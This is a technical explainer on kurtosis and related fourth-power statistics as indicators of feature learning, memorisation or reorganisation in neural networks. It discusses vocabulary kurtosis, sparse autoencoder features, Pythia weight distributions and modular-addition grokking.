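# Kurtosis of weights and activations as a sign of learning, memorisation or reorganisation in neural networks

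## What kurtosis measures in weights and activations

Kurtosis measures how much of a distribution's spread comes from rare extreme values. Researchers compute it on a network's weights or activations at intervals during training and plot the results as a curve, which often bends. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) reports that one version of the statistic climbed steeply in its language models during training, though it did not always move in one direction. Some researchers read such changes as signs that the network has learned features, has moved from memorising its examples to a general rule, or has rearranged its internal representation. Others trace the same changes to the training algorithm, the network's design, or a separate component trained alongside it. Choosing between these readings requires knowing which numbers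 went into the statistic and what values it takes when nothing interesting is happening.

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies what it receives by numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights, and between adjustments they are the same for every input. An activation is the number that one neuron, or unit, of the network outputs for a given input, so activations vary with the input. The width of a layer is its number of neurons. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer produces one activation per neuron at every token.

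The training loss measures the network's error on its training examples, and the optimiser is the rule that changes the weights to lower that loss. Researchers save copies of the network, called checkpoints, during training. A kurtosis curve plots kurtosis across successive checkpoints.

Generalisation is correct performance on data outside the training set. Memorisation is fitting particular training examples in a way that does not carry over to new ones. A low training loss is compatible with either, which is much of the reason for wanting an internal sign that separates them. The problem is clearest in grokking, where a network generalises long after it has fitted its training data, so the training loss is already near its floor and changes little when performance on new data improves. Representational reorganisation is a change in how a layer's activations relate inputs to one another,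 beyond a change of scale or coordinates. For example, a layer has reorganised if two inputs that used to produce similar activations now produce very different ones while other pairs have become more similar, but not if every activation has simply doubled.

### The statistic and its reference values

For a variable $X$ with mean $\mu$, kurtosis is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the squared variance:

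$$\mathrm{Kurt}(X)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[(X-\mu)^4]}{\left(\mathbb{E}[(X-\mu)^2]\right)^2}$$

A Gaussian (bell curve) has a kurtosis of 3. Excess kurtosis is kurtosis minus 3, so a Gaussian has an excess kurtosis of 0. Cox (2010), in *Speaking Stata*, warned that usage varies even among competent authors, and Vidmar and Vratanar (2025), in *Severe problems with kurtosis*, pointed out that Microsoft Excel and most statistical packages return excess kurtosis but call it "kurtosis". Two papers may therefore report the same layer's kurtosis as 0.2 and 3.2.

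The lowest possible kurtosis is 1, which occurs when a variable takes two values with equal probability, such as a fair coin toss scored as plus or minus one. A uniform distribution has kurtosis 1.8. A Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian, has kurtosis 6. Initial weights are usually drawn at random from a Gaussian or a uniform distribution, so the kurtosis of a weight matrix starts near 3 or near 1.8 respectively. A rise from 1.8 towards 3 during training may therefore mean only that many small updates have blurred the sharp edges of the initial uniform distribution.

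Adding a constant to every value, or multiplying every value by the same non-zero factor, does not change kurtosis. Perko (2025), in *Modified Equations for Stochastic Optimization*, stressed this property because it means that standardising the data cannot remove the effect of their kurtosis. Similarly, if regularisation shrinks a whole weight matrix by one common factor, the matrix's kurtosis stays the same, so any change in kurtosis reflects a change in the relative sizes of the weights.

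A distribution can have a kurtosis of 3 without being Gaussian. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026), a set of notes on the theory of separating mixed signals, gives a simple example. A variable that equals $a$ with probability $p$, $-a$ with probability $p$, and zero otherwise has a kurtosis of $1/(2p)$. This is exactly 3 when $p$ is one sixth, although the variable takes only three values.

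### Tails, peaks and clusters

Westfall (2014), in *Kurtosis as Peakedness, 1905-2014. R.I.P*, argues that kurtosis can be interpreted unambiguously only as a measure of tail extremity, meaning the outliers present in a sample or a distribution's propensity to produce them. He rejects the long-standing textbook description of kurtosis as "peakedness", arguing that values within one standard deviation of the mean usually contribute little to kurtosis.

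Kurtosis is the average of the fourth powers of the values after they have been rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A value half a standard deviation from the mean therefore adds about 0.06 to the sum, a value at four standard deviations adds 256, and a value at ten adds 10,000. Values within one standard deviation of the mean can add at most 1 to the kurtosis in total, whether the distribution is peaked or flat there. In a Gaussian, they make up 68 per cent of the values but supply less than 4 per cent of the kurtosis. If a layer's kurtosis rises from 3 to 50, at least 49 of the 50 must come from values more than one standard deviation from the mean.

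Some sources don't interpret kurtosis in terms of tails alone. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* describes it as dispersion around two points, the mean plus and minus one standard deviation, using an identity equivalent to $\mathrm{Kurt}(X)=1+\mathrm{Var}(Z^2)$, where $Z$ is the rescaled variable. Moving probability away from these "shoulders" raises kurtosis, whether it moves outwards or inwards. Perko calls the tail interpretation "somewhat misleading" for the same reason. The disagreement is smaller than it looks because rescaling fixes the variance. Probability that moves towards the centre has to be balanced by probability further out, and the fourth power gives nearly all the weight to the outer part.

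The kurtosis of a set of weights can rise even when no weight grows. If half of 1,000 weights are at +1 and half are at −1, the kurtosis is 1. If 990 of them then shrink to zero, leaving five at +1 and five at −1, the kurtosis rises to 100. A rising kurtosis curve is therefore consistent with a few weights growing much larger than the rest, but also with the rest shrinking.

"Tail" can also refer to how fast a density falls off towards infinity, which kurtosis does not measure. The three-valued variable above has no tail in this sense, yet its kurtosis can be arbitrarily high. Conversely, *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* mixes 999 parts of a uniform distribution with one part of a Laplace and obtains a variable whose excess kurtosis is about −1, even though its density far from the mean exceeds that of the matching Gaussian by a huge factor. A network at a checkpoint contains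 finitely many numbers, so any claim about decay towards infinity is an extrapolation, whereas distance from the mean in standard deviations can be computed directly. Below, "heavy-tailed" means having more extreme values than a Gaussian of the same variance.

Kurtosis is harder to interpret when a distribution has more than one peak. Perko restricts his interpretation to single-peaked distributions and says the meaning of kurtosis for others is perhaps not even well understood. For example, consider a neuron that learns to tell two groups of inputs apart, and whose activations start out Gaussian, with kurtosis 3. If training splits the activations into two equally large bell curves whose centres lie six of their own standard deviations apart, the kurtosis falls to about 1.4. If the neuron instead learns to respond to one input in a hundred and is silent otherwise, the kurtosis rises to about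 98. The neuron has learned a distinction in both cases, so whether kurtosis rises or falls depends on how common the category is.

Asymmetry also affects kurtosis, which is always at least one plus the square of the skewness, a measure of asymmetry based on third powers. Many networks pass their activations through a rectifier, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Applying a rectifier to Gaussian values raises their kurtosis from 3 to about 5.4, even without training, so measurements taken just before and just after the rectifier have different baselines.

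### Four quantities that share a name

Papers report "weight kurtosis" and "activation kurtosis" as if each were one thing. At least four quantities are in use.

| Quantity | Numbers that enter | Value for independent Gaussians of mean zero and equal variance | Highest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight kurtosis | all entries of one weight matrix | 3 | about the number of entries |
| Per-neuron kurtosis | one neuron's activations across inputs | 3 | about the number of inputs |
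| Per-token kurtosis | all neurons' activations at one token | 3 | about the width |
| Neuron-scale kurtosis | one typical size for each neuron, taken over inputs | close to 1 | the width |

Weight kurtosis can be computed from the checkpoint alone. It is high when a few connections are much stronger than the others, but also when whole rows of the matrix differ in scale. If every row is Gaussian, with standard deviation 1 in half the rows and 3 in the other half, the pooled entries have kurtosis 4.9, although no row is heavy-tailed on its own.

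Per-neuron kurtosis is high when a neuron responds strongly to a few inputs and weakly to the others. Plotting a single curve for a layer requires choosing how to combine the values from its neurons, and one extreme neuron can shift the mean far more than the median. Per-token kurtosis is high when a few coordinates account for most of the activity at a single position in the text. All of these quantities depend on the coordinate system used for the vectors.

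Neuron-scale kurtosis is the version that He and colleagues define, in order to measure outlier features, neurons whose activations are far larger than is typical for their layer. Let $X_{\alpha j}$ be the activation of neuron $j$ on input $\alpha$, with $n$ inputs and $d$ neurons. The calculation first reduces each neuron to its root-mean-square size over the inputs, and only then takes fourth powers:

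$$s_j=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\alpha=1}^{n}X_{\alpha j}^2},\qquad \mathrm{Kurt}=\frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}s_j^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}s_j^2\right)^2}$$

The result is 1 when all neurons have the same typical size and approaches $d$, the number of neurons, when one neuron is much larger than the others. The usual Gaussian reference value of 3 no longer applies. If all activations are independent Gaussians with mean zero and equal variance, a wide layer scores about $1+2/n$ over $n$ inputs. This gives 3 for a single input but 1.002 for a thousand, because averaging over inputs smooths out the differences between neurons. Over many inputs, a neuron-scale kurtosis of 3 therefore indicates considerable inequality. For example, a layer scores exactly 3 if one third of its neurons are equally active and the rest are silent.

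The formula also does not subtract the mean. A neuron that outputs the same large number for every input can therefore dominate the neuron-scale figure, even though its per-neuron kurtosis is undefined because it has no variance. He and colleagues found that subtracting the mean made no qualitative difference in their experiments, but this may not hold for other models.

The same training run can show kurtosis rising or falling, depending on which quantity is measured. The table below gives the activations of four neurons on three single-token inputs at two checkpoints.

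| | Early: neuron 1 | neuron 2 | neuron 3 | neuron 4 | Late: neuron 1 | neuron 2 | neuron 3 | neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Input C | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

At the early checkpoint, every row contains two 2s and two 0s. The mean is 1 and every deviation is plus or minus 1, so the per-token kurtosis is 1, the lowest possible value. At the late checkpoint, every row contains one 2 and three 0s. The mean is 0.5, the variance is 0.75, and the average fourth power of the deviations is about 1.31. The per-token kurtosis is therefore 1.31 divided by 0.5625, or 2.33, the highest possible value for four numbers.

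Neuron-scale kurtosis falls instead, from 2 to 1.33. Early on, the neurons' typical sizes are 2, 2, 0 and 0. Their fourth powers average 8 and their squares average 2, so the kurtosis is 8/2² = 2. Later, neurons 1 to 3 each have a mean square of 4/3 and neuron 4 stays at 0. The fourth powers of the typical sizes then average 4/3 and the squares average 1, so the kurtosis is 1.33. The two measures move in opposite directions even when neither subtracts the mean, since per-token kurtosis computed that way rises from 2 to 4.

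Both results are correct, because activity has become more concentrated at each token while spreading across more neurons over the whole set of inputs. A researcher might report that sparse features had emerged if they plotted only per-token kurtosis, or that dominant neurons had subsided if they plotted only neuron-scale kurtosis. Per-neuron kurtosis would help little here, because each neuron's output is constant at the early checkpoint and the statistic is therefore undefined.

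### Sampling error and the ceiling

Kurtosis estimates from small samples are noisy. For $n$ independent values from a Gaussian, which has a kurtosis of 3, the standard error is about $\sqrt{24/n}$. This is about 0.49 for one neuron's activations on 100 inputs, so estimates of 2.5 and 3.5 are both unremarkable. The standard error falls to 0.18 for a single token's activations in a layer of width 768, and to 0.006 for a $768 \times 768$ weight matrix, which has almost 590,000 entries. For such a matrix, even a kurtosis of 3.05 is strong evidence that the entries are no longer independent draws from one Gaussian, but it doesn't show what caused the change.

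The formula assumes independent values, but activations at neighbouring tokens in the same text are correlated, so the effective sample size is usually smaller than the token count. The formula also assumes a Gaussian distribution. With heavy tails the error is much larger, because the estimate depends heavily on a few extreme values that a given sample may not include. Cox drew 10,000 samples of 50 values each from a lognormal distribution, the exponential of a Gaussian, whose true kurtosis is 113.9. The estimates averaged 11.8, and the largest was 46.9.

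Kurtosis estimates improve only slowly as the sample grows. Vidmar and Vratanar took 1,000 samples of 100 values from the same lognormal distribution and computed the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for each, but none contained the true value. Even with samples of 1,000, most of their joint estimates of skewness and kurtosis were far from the true values. They conclude that reliable estimation takes thousands of observations, and they advise against computing kurtosis routinely.

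That advice is about inferring a population from a sample, so it applies to some of the four quantities more than others. All the entries of a weight matrix are available, so their kurtosis can be computed exactly. Per-neuron kurtosis depends on which inputs the researcher chose, so the advice applies to it fully. Using the same inputs at every checkpoint removes one source of spurious change in the estimate. If later checkpoints use more inputs, the estimate for a heavy-tailed neuron will tend to rise even if the neuron has not changed.

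The low estimates have a partly algebraic cause. The kurtosis of $n$ values cannot exceed

$$n-2+\frac{1}{n-1}$$

whatever distribution they came from. Cox traces this bound through several rediscoveries and notes when a sample attains it, which is when all values but one are equal. For 50 values the limit is 48.02, less than half the true kurtosis in his lognormal example, so no sample of that size could have given the right answer. For 100 values it is 98.01, and for 1,000 it is 998.001.

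Per-token and neuron-scale kurtosis are calculated across the neurons in a layer, so their maximum is higher in wider layers. A single dominant neuron pushes neuron-scale kurtosis towards 768 in a layer of 768 neurons and towards 4,096 in a layer of 4,096. A small model and a large one can therefore show a fivefold difference due to width alone. Dividing by the width gives the inverse participation ratio, a related measure of concentration, which has a maximum of one at any width. Its minimum still depends on width, since a perfectly even layer has a ratio of one over its width.

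The ceiling can also be used to check published numbers. He et al. report that in models with about 130 million parameters, peak kurtosis during training was over four orders of magnitude larger than at the start. Their default width at that size is 768, so their formula can only return values between 1 and 768, and the largest possible increase is 768-fold. Either the plotted quantity differs from the printed formula or "orders of magnitude" does not mean powers of ten. The paper also uses a second measure that avoids fourth powers. It divides the largest absolute activation at a token by the median absolute activation, then averages over inputs. This measure has no upper limit and correlated closely with kurtosis in their experiments, so the finding that some neurons come to dominate does not depend on the reported size of the kurtosis increase.

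## The case that learned features make weights heavier-tailed

A network starts with random weights, usually close to Gaussian, so any strong connections are due to chance. After training, a neuron that promotes the names of animals should connect strongly to a few dozen words and hardly at all to the tens of thousands of others. A few strong weights among many weak ones produce a high kurtosis, so on this view kurtosis rises because features are forming.

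The claim depends on the choice of coordinates. A sum of many small independent contributions is close to Gaussian, so a random direction has a kurtosis near 3 in almost any coordinates. So does a direction that carries real content, if the coordinates are unrelated to that content. The claim is therefore most plausible when the basis (the set of directions that define the coordinates) is already meaningful. For a language model, the obvious candidate is the vocabulary.

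A neuron's kurtosis can rise substantially when training changes its effect on only a few tokens. For example, suppose a random neuron's effects on a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens are Gaussian with standard deviation 1. If training raises the effect on 50 of those tokens to 10, the kurtosis rises from 3 to about 7.3, although the other 99.95 per cent of the values have not changed.

### Vocabulary kurtosis

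Most language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts that vector into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A token with a higher logit is more likely to come next. Each layer contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is a block of neurons. Each MLP neuron multiplies a fixed vector, its output weights, by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream.

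Because of this structure, multiplying a neuron's output weights $\mathbf{w}$ by the unembedding matrix $U$ gives a list of the neuron's direct effects on tokens. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) compute the excess kurtosis of this list, $\mathbf{w}U$, over the whole vocabulary. Like weight kurtosis, this "vocabulary kurtosis" requires no input text, but it leaves out whatever later layers do with the neuron's output.

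Avrahamy and colleagues tracked the median vocabulary kurtosis of each layer's neurons in OLMo-2-7B, an open language model, over 4 trillion tokens of training. The medians began near zero, rose sharply early on and then levelled off. The highest values were in layers 15 to 20 and in the final layers. Fully trained models from several other families also had their highest values in the middle-to-late layers.

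The authors conclude that vocabulary kurtosis is a learned property and not an artefact of the random start. That seems right, but the unembedding matrix also changes during training, and it can raise the figure by itself. If $\mathbf{w}$ is random, its effect on a token has a standard deviation proportional to the length of that token's column in $U$. Writing $\ell$ for this length, the ordinary kurtosis across tokens is about

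$$3\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell^4]}{\left(\mathbb{E}[\ell^2]\right)^2}$$

which equals 3 only when all columns have the same length. If one token in a hundred had a column five times as long as the others, a neuron with random weights would score about 14, an excess of 11. To separate the two contributions, one would pass random vectors through each checkpoint's own unembedding matrix and plot their kurtosis next to that of the real neurons. The authors compare the curve only with its starting point.

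The differences in kurtosis between layers are better evidence. All layers share one unembedding matrix, so unequal column lengths alone would raise every layer's kurtosis by about the same amount. The concentration of high kurtosis in particular layers must come from the neurons' own weights.

The median levelled off early in the run, so it is a poor guide to anything the model learned afterwards.

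### Whether high-kurtosis directions are interpretable

To check whether vocabulary kurtosis is higher for meaningful directions, Avrahamy and colleagues first compared "concept vectors" with random neurons from the same layers. Concept vectors are MLP neurons that Hong and colleagues (2025) had identified in two older models, Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B. Each promotes tokens from one recognisable concept, and removing these neurons damages the model's ability to produce knowledge about that concept. The median concept vector's vocabulary kurtosis was at the 90th percentile of the random neurons in Llama-2-7B and at the 95th in OLMo-7B.

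The separation is clear, but it partly reflects how concept vectors are identified. One criterion is that the neuron strongly promotes a coherent set of tokens, which tends to raise vocabulary kurtosis. The comparison also shows how often concept vectors have high kurtosis, whereas someone reading a curve needs to know how often high-kurtosis neurons are concept vectors. Suppose one neuron in a thousand is a concept vector. Half of concept vectors exceed the 90th percentile, but so do about 100 of every thousand neurons overall, so only about one high-kurtosis neuron in 200 would be a known concept vector. The others may also be interpretable, but the test doesn't show it.

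The second line of evidence comes closer to the reverse direction, because the authors searched for high kurtosis and then asked what they had found. Their method, ROTATE, starts from a neuron's weights $\mathbf{w}$ and looks for a vector $\mathbf{v}$ of the same length that minimises

$$-\lambda\log\left(1+\mathrm{Kurt}(\mathbf{v}U)\right)+1-\cos(\mathbf{w},\mathbf{v})$$

The first term rewards high vocabulary kurtosis (Kurt denotes excess kurtosis), the rest penalises rotation away from the original neuron, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. After each search, the method masks the tokens that stand out most and searches again, for 50 rounds. The resulting vectors are called "vocabulary channels".

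Neurons are split up because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Mixing these responses lowers kurtosis. If a neuron's effects on tokens are the sum of $m$ independent components with equal variance and the same excess kurtosis, the sum has $1/m$ of that excess. For example, ten components that each have an excess kurtosis of 20 produce a sum with an excess of 2. A neuron can therefore take on more features during training while its vocabulary kurtosis falls, which makes the median curve harder to interpret.

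In a test of the channels, a language model described each one from its top 50 tokens and the texts that most strongly activated it. A language model then wrote 40 sentences that matched the description and 40 that did not. A channel passed if the neuron's peak activation was significantly higher on the matching sentences. In two layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 71 and 58 per cent of channels passed, compared with 46 and 47 per cent in two layers of Gemma-2-2B-it. The random baseline was between 17 and 25 per cent.

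Removing a channel from a neuron's output weights made that channel's tokens 87 to 90 per cent less frequent, on average, in text decoded from what remained. Removing a different channel from the same neuron made those tokens 14 to 24 per cent more frequent on average, with standard deviations of 55 to 60 points. The large drop is good evidence that the channels carry the concepts their tokens suggest, at least when a model decodes the weights in isolation.

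High kurtosis alone was not enough to find meaningful directions, however. FastICA, an older algorithm that also seeks high-kurtosis directions, scored 25 per cent on the sentence test, about the same as chance, when applied to the token vectors most similar and most opposed to each neuron. ROTATE itself often converged on "glitch tokens", which appeared too rarely in training for the model to learn much about them, leaving their vectors with extreme lengths. These tokens gave some of the highest kurtosis values but no meaning, and had to be excluded by hand.

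A neuron can be useful without having high vocabulary kurtosis. Avrahamy and colleagues acknowledge that some known components, such as neurons that regulate the model's confidence or process token positions, work in directions unrelated to the vocabulary.

### Earlier uses on sparse autoencoders

Researchers had used kurtosis in a meaningful basis before, mostly on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a separate network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a few active units. Researchers treat each unit as a candidate feature, and its decoder weights give the direction it adds to the reconstruction.

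Nanda (2023), in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, trained an SAE on the 2,048 MLP neurons of a one-layer language model and computed the kurtosis of each feature's decoder weights across those neurons. Almost all the features had higher kurtosis than random Gaussian directions, and the highest reached about 1,700. A kurtosis that high across 2,048 neurons means that one neuron carries roughly 91 per cent of the feature's squared weight, if the rest is evenly spread. Nanda took this to mean that the neuron basis is privileged, so the trained directions line up with individual neurons more than random directions would.

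He also found that about 92 per cent of the features were dense, meaning that their ten largest weights accounted for less than 35 per cent of the sum of squared weights. The two findings are compatible because kurtosis uses fourth powers, which give large weights much more influence. If ten neurons each carry 2 per cent of the squared weight and the remaining weights are Gaussian, the feature counts as dense but has a kurtosis of about 10. Kurtosis can therefore reveal a slight preference for certain neurons in a feature that is mostly spread out.

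Nanda did not study whether the features concentrated on fewer neurons were easier to interpret. He also could not rule out that the SAE had learned noisy versions of sparser features. The weights belong to the SAE, so showing that their structure comes from the language model would require a comparison with SAEs fitted to untrained networks.

Bloom (2024), in *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, multiplied the decoder weights of SAE features from layer 8 of GPT-2 small by the unembedding matrix, which gives each feature one value per vocabulary token. He then sorted the features by the standard deviation, skewness and kurtosis of these values. The idea came from Gurnee and colleagues (2024), who had found that neurons that recur across separately trained GPT-2 models tend to have high vocabulary kurtosis.

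The features with the highest kurtosis promoted very small sets of tokens, such as closing brackets or closing quotation marks. But other features with an obvious interpretation had low kurtosis, such as "partition features", which raised the logits of about half the vocabulary and lowered those of the other half, depending on whether a token began with a space or a capital letter.

Class size explains most of this, just as the kurtosis of a neuron's activations depends on how common its category is. Suppose a feature raises every token in a class by the same amount and leaves the others unchanged. If the class makes up a fraction $p$ of the vocabulary, the kurtosis is $1/(p(1-p))-3$. The table applies this formula to token classes that Bloom counted in GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

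| Class of tokens | Tokens in class | Kurtosis of a perfect feature for it |
|---|---|---|
| Starts with a space | 33,135 | 1.5 |
| All capital letters | 2,775 | 16 |
| All digits | 1,691 | 28 |
| Punctuation | 529 | 93 |

Every feature in the table separates its class perfectly, so the kurtosis differs only because the classes differ in size.

### Weight histograms during training

Pooling all the entries of a weight matrix, in the network's own coordinates, gives less favourable evidence. *Basic facts about language models during training* (2023), from the AI safety company Conjecture, examined five models from Pythia, a suite released by the research group EleutherAI with checkpoints every 1,000 training steps. The models range from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters under their current names.

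Conjecture compared histograms of the weights with standard distributions but did not compute kurtosis. The MLP weights began Gaussian and came to resemble a logistic distribution, which has a kurtosis of 4.2, within the first few thousand of about 140,000 steps. The weights in attention's query, key and value matrices, which control what information each token takes from which tokens, changed in the same way at around step 20,000. Both changes occurred in all the model sizes. No standard distribution fitted well, because the far tails were heavier than a logistic's while the bulk of the weights looked mostly Gaussian.

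So far this agrees with the view that learning makes weights heavier-tailed. Conjecture suggested that the weights may be adapting to the statistics of language, in which a few words are very common and most are rare. It also suggested that the shift may be related to the steep early fall in training loss.

The exception is the attention output matrix, which writes the result of attention into the residual stream. Its weights stayed mostly Gaussian throughout. Conjecture suggested that training conditions this matrix poorly or that a near-Gaussian shape is optimal for it, but could not tell which. If the second explanation is correct, a matrix can be well trained with no visible change in kurtosis, so a flat kurtosis curve is only weak evidence that nothing has been learned. This would be expected if the matrix's features do not line up with the raw coordinates.

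The timing is another difficulty for this case. Conjecture also looked at singular vectors, the main directions along which a matrix stretches its inputs, and listed the tokens that each one promoted. These lists stayed uninterpretable long after the histograms had changed shape, and resembled their final versions only near the end of training. Conjecture noted that singular vectors may be a poor place to look for features, but taken at face value, the result means that most of the change in shape came before the recognisable content.

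In the comments on Conjecture's post, one reader asked whether the final shape of the weight distribution helps the network or is a side effect of training. He proposed starting a new model from weights with that distribution, for example by shuffling the weights of a trained model, to see whether it trained faster. Conjecture predicted a small early gain and did not know of anyone who had tried it. Weight kurtosis is limited as a sign of learning because shuffling the entries of a matrix destroys everything the network has learned there without changing the kurtosis. Shuffling would change vocabulary kurtosis, which depends on the position of each weight.

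### Non-Gaussian shapes without learned content

In a follow-up, Conjecture's *Addendum*, the company proposed that the final shape may come mainly from the architecture, with little contribution from the data. In a residual network, each layer adds its output to what it received. With two layers that multiply by random matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$, the whole network computes

$$(I+W_2)(I+W_1)=I+W_1+W_2+W_2W_1$$

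where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Each term is one path through the network, and deeper networks have paths with longer products. The product of Gaussian variables is not Gaussian. For independent $X$ and $Y$ with mean zero, the fourth moments and the variances both multiply, so

$$\mathrm{Kurt}(XY)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[X^4]\,\mathbb{E}[Y^4]}{\left(\mathbb{E}[X^2]\,\mathbb{E}[Y^2]\right)^2}=3\times 3=9$$

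A product of three has kurtosis 27, and a product of $k$ has kurtosis $3^k$. No data and no training enter into this.

Conjecture simulated such a network and compared its singular values with those of trained Pythia matrices. Singular values are the amounts by which a matrix stretches vectors along its main directions. The histograms looked most alike at simulated depths of 10 to 20, a range that includes the Pythia model's 16 layers. The idea also implies that later layers should be more Gaussian, since fewer multiplications remain before the output. This was approximately true of the matrices that write a block's output. It was not true of those that take its input, and some of these became heavier-tailed towards the end of the network.

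The resemblance in singular values does not carry over to the kurtosis of the weights. An entry of $W_2W_1$ is a sum of $n$ products, where $n$ is the width, and summing brings the result back towards a Gaussian. For a product of $k$ independent $n\times n$ Gaussian matrices, the kurtosis of an entry is

$$3\left(1+\frac{2}{n}\right)^{k-1}$$

With $n=1$ this gives the 9 and 27 above. The *Addendum* used a width of 1,024, at which a product of two matrices has kurtosis 3.006 and a product of sixteen has 3.09. Both are far below a logistic distribution's 4.2. Conjecture also did not show how training would transfer the distribution's shape from the whole untrained network in the simulation to the single trained matrices in the histograms.

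Products of single numbers do occur in training, because the gradient of a weight (the slope that tells the optimiser how to change it) is, for one token, an activation multiplied by an error signal. If both were independent Gaussians, the gradients across a matrix would have kurtosis 9 before the network had learned anything. But the optimiser averages gradients over a batch, which cuts the excess kurtosis from 6 to $6/B$ for $B$ independent tokens. Pythia's batches contain about 2 million tokens, so almost no excess would remain. Consistent with this, Conjecture found that the gradients began Gaussian and became logistic only at about step 20,000. This change could happen if a few tokens came to dominate each weight's gradient. They would do so once neurons had learned to respond only to rare inputs, so the heavier tails would be a result of learning.

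The product explanation is therefore a weak rival account of weight kurtosis. It does show that random matrices can produce strongly non-Gaussian singular values, so a non-Gaussian distribution of singular values is not by itself evidence of learned content. This argument does not rule out effects of the optimiser, which are a separate possible explanation.

The best support for this view is the rise in vocabulary kurtosis from near zero in OLMo-2-7B. It is measured in a meaningful basis, the vocabulary, and the increase differs between layers in a way that the unembedding's column lengths cannot explain. But a high value shows only that a neuron favours a few tokens. A neuron that promotes closing brackets wherever one is due would score highly, as would one that promotes the next few words of a single memorised passage. Vocabulary kurtosis uses no text, so it can't distinguish passages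 the network trained on from new ones. ROTATE's sentence test uses newly written text, but it checks whether a neuron responds to a theme, not whether the network then predicts the right word.

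## The case that a fourth-power statistic separates generalising from memorising neurons

Researchers can use modular addition to test whether a statistic distinguishes a learned rule from memorised examples, because they know the task's rule exactly and can force a network to memorise. On this task, a statistic closely related to kurtosis divides a small network's neurons into two groups. Removing one group mostly destroys the memorised answers, and removing the other mostly destroys the rule. This division works only after a change of basis. In the raw weights, learning the rule lowers a neuron's kurtosis.

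### Modular addition and periodic weights

Networks often grok on modular addition, which is clock arithmetic. With a modulus of 97, the numbers run from 0 to 96 and then start again, so 60 + 50 gives 13. There are only 97², or 9,409, possible questions. A network trained on some of them can store those answers, but it can answer the rest reliably only if it has found the rule.

In the simplest version, the network has one hidden layer. Each hidden neuron has three lists of 97 weights, with one weight for each possible value of the first number $m$, the second number $n$ and the answer $q$. The neuron adds its weight for $m$ to its weight for $n$, squares the sum, and multiplies the result by its answer weights to give each answer a score.

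Networks that generalise on this task end up with lists shaped like waves. For a neuron with frequency $k$, let $\omega=2\pi k/97$ and let the three lists be

$$U_m=\cos(\omega m+a),\qquad V_n=\cos(\omega n+b),\qquad W_q=\cos(\omega q+a+b)$$

where the phases $a$ and $b$ shift the waves sideways. Squaring $U_m+V_n$ produces the cross term $2U_mV_n$, which contains $\cos(\omega(m+n)+a+b)$. Multiplying this by $W_q$ gives, among other terms,

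$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cos\big(\omega(m+n-q)\big)$$

This is largest when $q$ is the correct answer. The other terms still contain the phases, which differ between neurons, so these terms largely cancel across a wide layer. A single frequency gives some wrong answers nearly as high a score, but every frequency gives the correct answer its highest score, so adding them up makes that answer stand out. This works whether or not the network has seen the pair $(m,n)$ before, whereas memorising an answer doesn't require the weights to follow a wave.

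### The inverse participation ratio

A Fourier transform rewrites a list of weights as a sum of waves, with a coefficient for each frequency. If the list is a single wave, nearly all the coefficients are zero. The inverse participation ratio (IPR), the relative of kurtosis mentioned earlier, measures this concentration. For coefficients $c_1,\dots,c_N$,

$$\mathrm{IPR}=\frac{\sum_i |c_i|^4}{\left(\sum_i |c_i|^2\right)^2}$$

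Its values lie between $1/N$ and 1. Replacing the sums with averages shows how it relates to kurtosis:

$$\frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i |c_i|^4}{\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i |c_i|^2\right)^2}=N\times\mathrm{IPR}$$

The left-hand side is kurtosis computed without subtracting the mean. Subtracting it makes little difference for a concentrated list. If only one of 97 coefficients is non-zero, the ratio is 97 and the ordinary kurtosis is 95.

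The IPR of a perfect wave varies between papers because they use different forms of the Fourier transform. The complex transform represents a cosine by two equal coefficients, one for frequency $k$ and one for $-k$, which gives an IPR of 1/2. Counting the pair as one frequency gives 1. In a basis of real sines and cosines, the IPR depends on the phase $\varphi$ and equals $\cos^4\varphi+\sin^4\varphi$, which lies between 1/2 and 1. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) gives the exact wave solution an IPR of 1, whereas *Grokking vs. Learning* (Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues, 2025) treats values around 1/2 as the mark of a single-frequency neuron. An IPR of 0.5 may therefore indicate a perfect wave or, if each pair is counted as one frequency, a neuron with about 70 per cent of its squared weight in one frequency.

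### The same learning lowers one kurtosis and raises the other

Suppose one of a neuron's lists starts as 97 random Gaussian weights and training turns it into a pure cosine. Over a whole number of cycles, a cosine has mean 0, its square averages 1/2 and its fourth power averages 3/8. The kurtosis of the raw weights is therefore

$$\frac{3/8}{(1/2)^2}=1.5$$

which is half the Gaussian value. A wave has no outliers, since it never exceeds its own amplitude and spends much of its time near it. The Fourier coefficients of the same 97 weights change in the opposite direction.

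| | Random Gaussian weights | Pure cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Kurtosis of the raw weights | 3 | 1.5 |
| IPR under the complex transform | about 0.02 | 0.5 |
| 97 × IPR | about 2 | 48.5 |

(The baseline in the last row is 2 instead of 3 because each complex coefficient combines two Gaussian parts.)

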